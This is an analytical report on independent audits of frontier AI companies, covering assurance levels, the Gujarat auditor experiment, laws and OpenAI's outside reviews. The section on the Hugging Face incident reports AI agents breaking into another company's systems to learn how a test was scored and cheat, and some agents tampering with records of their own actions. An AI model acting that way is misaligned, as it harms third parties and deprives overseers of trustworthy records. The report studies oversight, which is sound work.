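The authors call the costs loose estimates, and the two dates in 2027 assume that significant investment starts soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those within three months of the best available systems. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

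So the levels within reach can catch mistakes and sloppiness. A reader who suspects a company of lying would get little reassurance from AAL-1, and only somewhat more from AAL-2.

### Five requirements for a single review

The first requirement is access. A reviewer needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out how much harm it could do if they failed, and may need to see its internal activity to find out why it behaves as it does. Ordinary customer access causes problems even for simple tests. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. They also report that reviewers rarely get more than a few weeks. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

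Expertise matters most when a reviewer finds nothing. If a novice fails to get a model to design a working cyberattack, the failure may reflect the novice's lack of skill more than the model's limits. No single organisation is likely to have experts in biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and company governance, so the proposal calls for a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole report.

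Reviewers also need freedom to choose their methods. A company that picks the questions can steer a review away from its own weak points without hiding any documents. Under the proposal, auditors would set their own measures and pass marks, and widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. The company would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. Auditors could register their methods and criteria before seeing any results, which would stop them from changing the pass marks afterwards.

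The company must not control publication. Suppose a faulty model has an even chance of passing any one review. A company that commissions three independent reviews and publishes only the best has a 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 chance of getting a favourable report. Most reviewers now work under confidential contracts, and some developers do not name them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would be recorded. This seems fair to both sides, but only if the company agrees to publication before it knows the result.

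Finally, findings need an expiry date, or conditions under which they lapse. Under the proposal, the faster something can change, the more often it is checked. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. If the company changed something a finding depended on, the certification would lapse or drop a level until someone had reviewed it again.

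A review can meet the other four requirements and still mislead customers. Suppose skilled reviewers spend three months with a model, with full access and their own tests, and find that it cannot break into a well-defended network in a one-hour session without tools. The company publishes the whole report. Three weeks later it releases a product in which the same model can work unattended for days and run its own code. The report is still accurate about the sessions tested, but customers who read it will probably assume that it covers the product they are using. If the reviewers had stated that the finding applied only to one-hour sessions without tools, it would have lapsed when the product was released.

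### What happened when factories stopped paying their own auditors

A reviewer can meet all five requirements and still soften the report to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

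In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, some auditors were probably making up at least part of their readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

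Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have an audit from a private firm. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

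- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's, divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, and then averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

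The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely in this way, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the fund was paying, so the improvement did not come from the scheme attracting more honest firms.

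About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, probably because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty only when pollution was extreme. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high.

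Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding. On a tentative estimate, the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

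Some of this would be hard to copy in AI. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe, but a second team testing a model may get a different result because it is more skilled or because the company has updated the model, so it is risky to tie pay to agreement between teams. Random assignment is also less useful when auditors are few and specialized, since an expert on deceptive models can't stand in for an expert on viruses. Central payment doesn't depend on repeatable results or interchangeable auditors.

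### Who could pay for audits of AI companies?

Charities and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without endorsing one, and call for progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

A fund run by a regulator would be closest to the Gujarat scheme. If the regulator also chose the auditors, companies could not pick a lenient one, though a government that wanted a national company to succeed might pick one for it. An industry-wide levy would raise money similarly, but if an industry body managed it, the audited companies would still collectively employ their auditors.

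Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and insurance may suit everyday operating risks better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Large customers such as hospitals and banks could also pay for reviews, since they would want the truth about the products they buy. However, they have less interest in a model that the developer uses only internally, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Charities have no sales to protect, but a reviewer they fund still depends on the company for access.

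The small number of frontier developers is another reason to prefer a central fund. Accountants often doubt an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. The evidence from Gujarat best supports a public fund, provided that it also stops companies from choosing their auditors. If developers could still choose, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency no matter who paid them.

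### Who would audit the auditors?

In Gujarat the engineering colleges checked the auditors' work. The United States has a permanent body that checks auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit people whom AI companies also want. It could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. Several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. A separate programme would accredit individual auditors,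 offering a basic qualification and specialities such as biosecurity.

In accounting, an oversight body can punish a bad audit after finding it, but it does not remove the incentive to do one, because listed companies still hire their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform did not require this.

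California has begun to build a lighter version. CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, were signed on 9 September 2026. Despite the headline, neither law requires a company to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must also turn down work where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

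Auditors register mainly by submitting information about their services, qualifications and procedures, so registration is weak evidence of quality. A voluntary second tier will give state credentials to "independent verification organizations". On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of stationing these organisations inside frontier AI companies.

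### Does any law require outside review?

No US state yet requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Illinois will be the first, starting in 2028, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), be free of financial conflicts. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

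The law therefore deals with expertise and publication, but the audit is only annual, and the company still hires the auditor. The Act lets Illinois charge large developers fees to cover the state's own costs, and legislators could create a similar fee to pay auditors. The maximum penalty for a first violation, including failing to get an audit, is $1 million, about the cost of a single AAL-2 audit. It rises to $3 million for later violations.

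The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* should make early reviews easier. Under one of its definitions, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give reviewers access before launch without triggering the duties that come with a release.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. Developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

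A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Because so few evaluators are available, many signatories could use the second exception. A developer can also decline to sign and show its compliance with the AI Act another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues were writing.

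### Objections to outside audits

Companies worry about leaks, since an auditor with deep access could lose a model's weights to a thief or carry one client's methods to another. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on its monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small models outside real products. These precautions should be enough for documents and interviews. AAL-3 is riskier because many more people would have access for years.

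Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The Illinois law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them about 0.2% of their revenue. Staff time and release delays could cost more than the fee. The concern is serious for start-ups. NTIA recorded warnings from several organisations that compulsory certification or licensing before release would protect established companies from new competitors. A revenue threshold addresses most of this concern, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model.

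There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, over 100 of whom were technical staff at the UK institute. They suggest training academics, hiring specialists from accounting and security firms, and giving auditors some legal protection against lawsuits over honest findings. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to judge. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let them do narrower tasks if they disclosed the stake. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, although it weakens the independence that outside auditors are meant to provide.

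Another objection is that nobody has agreed what auditors should measure. Different teams use different tests and different definitions of a dangerous capability, and a fixed standard could be out of date within months. One proposal is to keep the goals stable and let the methods change. An industry group of evaluators has also published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access, independence and conflicts of interest. Even without a common standard, auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, but only if the promise is specific. Many current claims about safeguards have been found too vague to verify.

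The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because people relax when they hear that someone has checked. Investors trusted Enron's audited accounts. Even in a well-regulated market, many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its scope and anything the auditor could not examine. They also acknowledge that an AAL-1 review would not qualify as an audit by some other fields' standards, but they still call it one. A company with an AAL-1 report could truthfully advertise its model as "independently audited", and few customers would know to ask about the level. A rule on disclosing the level would have to cover advertisements as well as the report.

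## How independent have outside reviews of AI companies been?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills worked together, without permission, to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. At the end of that month, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study the agents' behavior. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an AI safety non-profit. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and joined them under contract to METR.

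*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) covers the terms of the reviewers' access as well as their findings. OpenAI had agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe those terms in a general way. The terms show how much control a company can keep over a review even when it pays no fee.

### Six days at OpenAI

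The original plan was two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July, the day the two sides reached their agreement. OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August. That total of six days is less than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect even at their lowest AI Assurance Level.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and wrote during a run. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could have given a distorted picture of what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit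 that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents.

The reviewers could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems and had to ask staff for data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. But OpenAI had said at Black Hat, a security conference, that related behaviour began in training in May and that agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine the behaviour in May or the later compromises.

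The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and they resemble questions that METR had published in July as a guide to such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

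It is useful to know how a faulty test contributed to the behaviour. But the agreement left out METR's own question about how the behaviour had arisen in OpenAI's training, so readers learn very little about that. The investigators also agreed not to assess the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans for preventing another breach.

The August report also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet, and readers can't judge it from the August report.

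### Free credits and AI assistants

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. It accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at the lowest assurance level to cost roughly that much. Credits are a weaker incentive than a fee because they do not pay anyone's salary, but the investigators could not have done their work without them.

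The reason is the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens each, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, they would contain nearly 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent check that summary, it suggested that the summary might have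 exaggerated the problem.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. This created a conflict of interest, because the model was summarising evidence about an attack in which it had taken part. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Without the analysis agents, they would have had to leave most of the transcripts unread. Using another developer's model would have removed part of the problem, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to be shared outside the company.

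### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which included almost everything of interest because nearly all the evidence came from its internal records. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

One restriction was on quoting the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a task. This text is the most direct evidence of why an agent did something, though it may be incomplete or misleading. The investigators quoted more than a hundred passages of it in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, but readers have to trust that these are fair.

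The investigators' main protection was a sentence on the report's first page saying that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. For example, the report mentions that OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators could have changed the first-page sentence to warn readers.

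The statement gives a company a reason to limit what it removes, because a warning at the top of a report would look bad. But the investigators decide what counts as important, and OpenAI may have removed other material that they considered minor.

### What the review added

OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the outsiders' findings. The public also has a separate account from the outsiders, whom OpenAI does not employ, but they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims.

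Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of those active at the time joined it anyway. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale, which matters for every future review that relies on such records.

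The investigators also tested whether the data were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This method is good at finding large gaps but can easily miss small ones. If transcripts were missing for 1% of the messages, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a sample of 100 included none of those messages. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators found nothing to contradict this.

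### Why METR accepts these terms

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions. They also argue that OpenAI deserves credit for bringing them in during its own investigation, and that the arrangement sets a good precedent.

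No law required OpenAI to give METR access, and if METR had insisted on unlimited access, it would probably have got none. The public would then have had only OpenAI's account. But everyone who drafts such a report has a reason to want another invitation. Because METR refuses fees, it avoids the pressure on Gujarat's auditors, who were paid by the factories they audited, but it still can't work without access that companies control.

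Critics have focused on how little the investigators could do in the time they had. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the six days and the reliance on AI agents, and concludes that the result is "not exactly a complete study". The magazine is hardly neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators largely agree with it on this point. Greenblatt wrote in August that the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

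### OpenAI's case for confidentiality

OpenAI's main argument in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is that having outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements lets it share information it would otherwise keep to itself. It has given some assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI reviews assessors' planned publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all assessors payment or credits, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

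Some of this is clearly justified. A report could reveal an unrepaired security flaw or a training method that competitors would copy. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles it issued in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do the same.

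But the contract excerpts OpenAI published alongside its argument go much further than protecting secrets. Assessors had to get written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential, and so did any work an assessor produced using those models. If OpenAI never released a model, an assessor could not publish findings about it without permission, however alarming they were. One excerpt made the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not have told readers about the restrictions.

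The August investigation was an improvement on those excerpts. The public learned a good deal about the main model in the attack, even though it was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated stronger publication rights in an earlier and broader review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

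METR examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It judged that in February and March they could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to shut down, though it expected that to become easier for them within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval for the whole report.

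A company could still protect itself by leaving the project, and METR would not tell the public if it left before approving the release of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers could not know whether a fifth had joined and withdrawn. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text doesn't note their removal. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though customers choosing between Anthropic and Google would have found them useful.

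A reader of the summary commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This is mostly right, although a company that regulators are investigating may need a favourable outside report quite badly. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

### Testing by governments before release

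A government institute does not depend on AI companies for its funding. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart both test models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with both institutes and with private assessors such as METR and Apollo Research. It said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch.

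Seeing the final candidates is valuable because a developer may change a model between an early test and its release. Access to early versions is also useful because it leaves more time to fix whatever the testers find.

Public money removes one source of pressure, but the testing was voluntary, and neither institute had the legal power to delay o3. OpenAI also decided what went into the system card, the main public document about the model. It answered that it reported outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge relevance. An institute that depends on voluntary access also has much the same reason as METR to avoid offending a developer.

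### The assessors OpenAI promised

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord under which an independent auditor or evaluator should assess whether their safety controls work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

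On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, but their assignments differ a good deal.

**Apollo Research**'s *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could tell. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

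Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The confirmation requirement keeps Apollo from reporting gossip as a finding, but it also means the public might never learn the details of an employee's warning about something undocumented.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. The two have agreed in principle to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

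Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, under terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models.

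The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. This lets the assessors appeal above OpenAI's managers, but a committee of OpenAI's own foundation is not a substitute for a regulator.

Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count for much as independent review.

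| Review | Who chose the scope | What reviewers saw | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; interviews with nine researchers | No fee; about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
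| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR, with the companies' agreement | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public information | No fee under METR's usual policy; companies supplied access | METR, but companies approved the use of non-public information |
| Government testing of o3, 2025 | Voluntary arrangement on "key risks" | Early versions and final candidates | Governments funded the institutes | OpenAI decided what its system card included |
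| Transluce pilot, from December 2026 | OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

### Employee-like access?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the pilots fall well short of it. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably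 deter anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment. According to thezvi, nobody had a good answer.

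OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this may be true, and a company that has just had a serious security incident has good reason to be careful about whom it lets in. But an assessor who has to ask permission for each conversation is not fully independent.

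The scope of the assessments is a more serious limitation than the access. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator. The first phase also excludes release decisions, internal disagreements and pressure on safety staff. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not yet settled the details.

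## Can affected communities hold AI companies to their safety claims?

OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and negotiated what they would examine. The people who would suffer if its safety claims were false had no say in either decision. Those people include users who act on a chatbot's bad medical advice, job applicants rejected by hiring software and, for the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover, almost everyone.

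Social accountability means arrangements that let affected people get information, demand answers and bring about consequences. Most evidence on it comes from public services and factories in poorer countries, where researchers have run large experiments. AI companies have tried only parts of it.

### Information, voice, answers and consequences

Accountability to affected people has four parts. They need information about what an organisation has done, and a voice, meaning a way to put their views to whoever makes the decisions. The organisation must be obliged to give them a reasoned answer, and must face consequences if that answer is poor, such as a fine, a lost contract or a compulsory repair. Job applicants in New York had little information, because most employers posted no audit of their hiring software, and little voice, because the city's hotline misrouted most test calls about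 it.

Communities can have more or less say in a decision. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight types of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, and many of the paper's examples come from that programme.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's label | What citizens can do |
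|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Attend while officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Listen, comment or advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

Consultation can change a decision. In Denver, local shopkeepers were overcharging residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the planners were free to ignore them. When residents of New Haven, Connecticut, complained that they had played no part in drawing up a grant proposal, officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health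 clinic. Arnstein calls consultation on its own a sham, because it gives people no assurance that their views will count.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification. It ranks programmes by how much power residents have, not by their results, so residents with full control of a programme could still run it badly.

In *Social Accountability*, a review that draws mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations, Fox (2015) distinguishes voice from "teeth", the state's capacity to respond to it. Teeth include penalties for officials and reforms that stop a problem from recurring. Fox calls a project tactical if it gives local people information and relies on their voice alone. A strategic project also makes it safer to speak up, connects people with allies elsewhere, and strengthens the authorities that can act on complaints. Tactical projects have had mixed results, but Fox finds strategic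 ones much more promising.

An experiment in India shows the value of requiring officials to answer requests. Officials ignored most poor applicants for food ration cards. Applicants who also used India's right-to-information law to ask about the status of their application consistently got their cards, and only bribery worked as well. Officials who ignore such a request can face a fine, although Fox notes that the experiment could not establish why they complied.

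In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken tested ways to reduce theft from village road projects. Government audits cut the share of funds that went missing from 24% to 16%, while monitoring by villagers had little effect. Many development officials concluded that audits work and community monitoring does not, but Fox points out that the audits rarely led to official penalties. Local officials mainly feared how their neighbours would react to the auditors' findings, which were due to be made public in the villages.

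Fox does not present these cases as proof. Sorting projects after seeing the results also makes it easy to call the successful ones strategic.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The best-known evidence for community monitoring comes from rural Uganda. In *Power to the People* (2009), the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported an experiment with 50 government clinics, half of which they chose at random for a new programme. Local organisations gave villagers and staff information about their clinic's performance, met each group separately, and then brought the two together to agree on improvements. Fox summarises the results as a 33% fall in child deaths and a 20% rise in the use of outpatient services.

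*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested a programme modelled as closely as possible on that one. The researchers randomly assigned 376 health centres to receive all of the programme, only parts of it, or none. About half received only parts. The main comparison is between the centres that received all of it and those that received none, 187 in total, with 7,288 households around them.

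On average, about 100 people came to each community meeting, and about 50 residents and four staff to each joint meeting. Facilitators returned every six months to check whether both sides had kept their promises.

Twenty months after the programme began, villagers were no more likely to monitor or pressure the staff. Clinic use and child deaths did not measurably change either. The quality of care rose by 0.070 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.077, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a weak effect. The most useful gain was that centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs.

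The later trial was much larger, so it is better evidence of what such a programme would do under similar conditions. The first result may still have been right, because health in Uganda had improved a good deal in the ten years between the trials, which left less room for a large effect. Raffler and colleagues did find a significant fall in child mortality in the areas where it was still high at the start.

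The researchers offer several explanations for the villagers' inaction. Fewer than 20% of households in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings. Villagers could not easily tell whether a clinic lacked drugs because its staff were careless or because the government had not sent any. They also had no realistic way to punish a bad nurse, but local government health officials did. Where those officials attended the meetings, care improved nearly twice as much. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly choose which meetings officials would attend.

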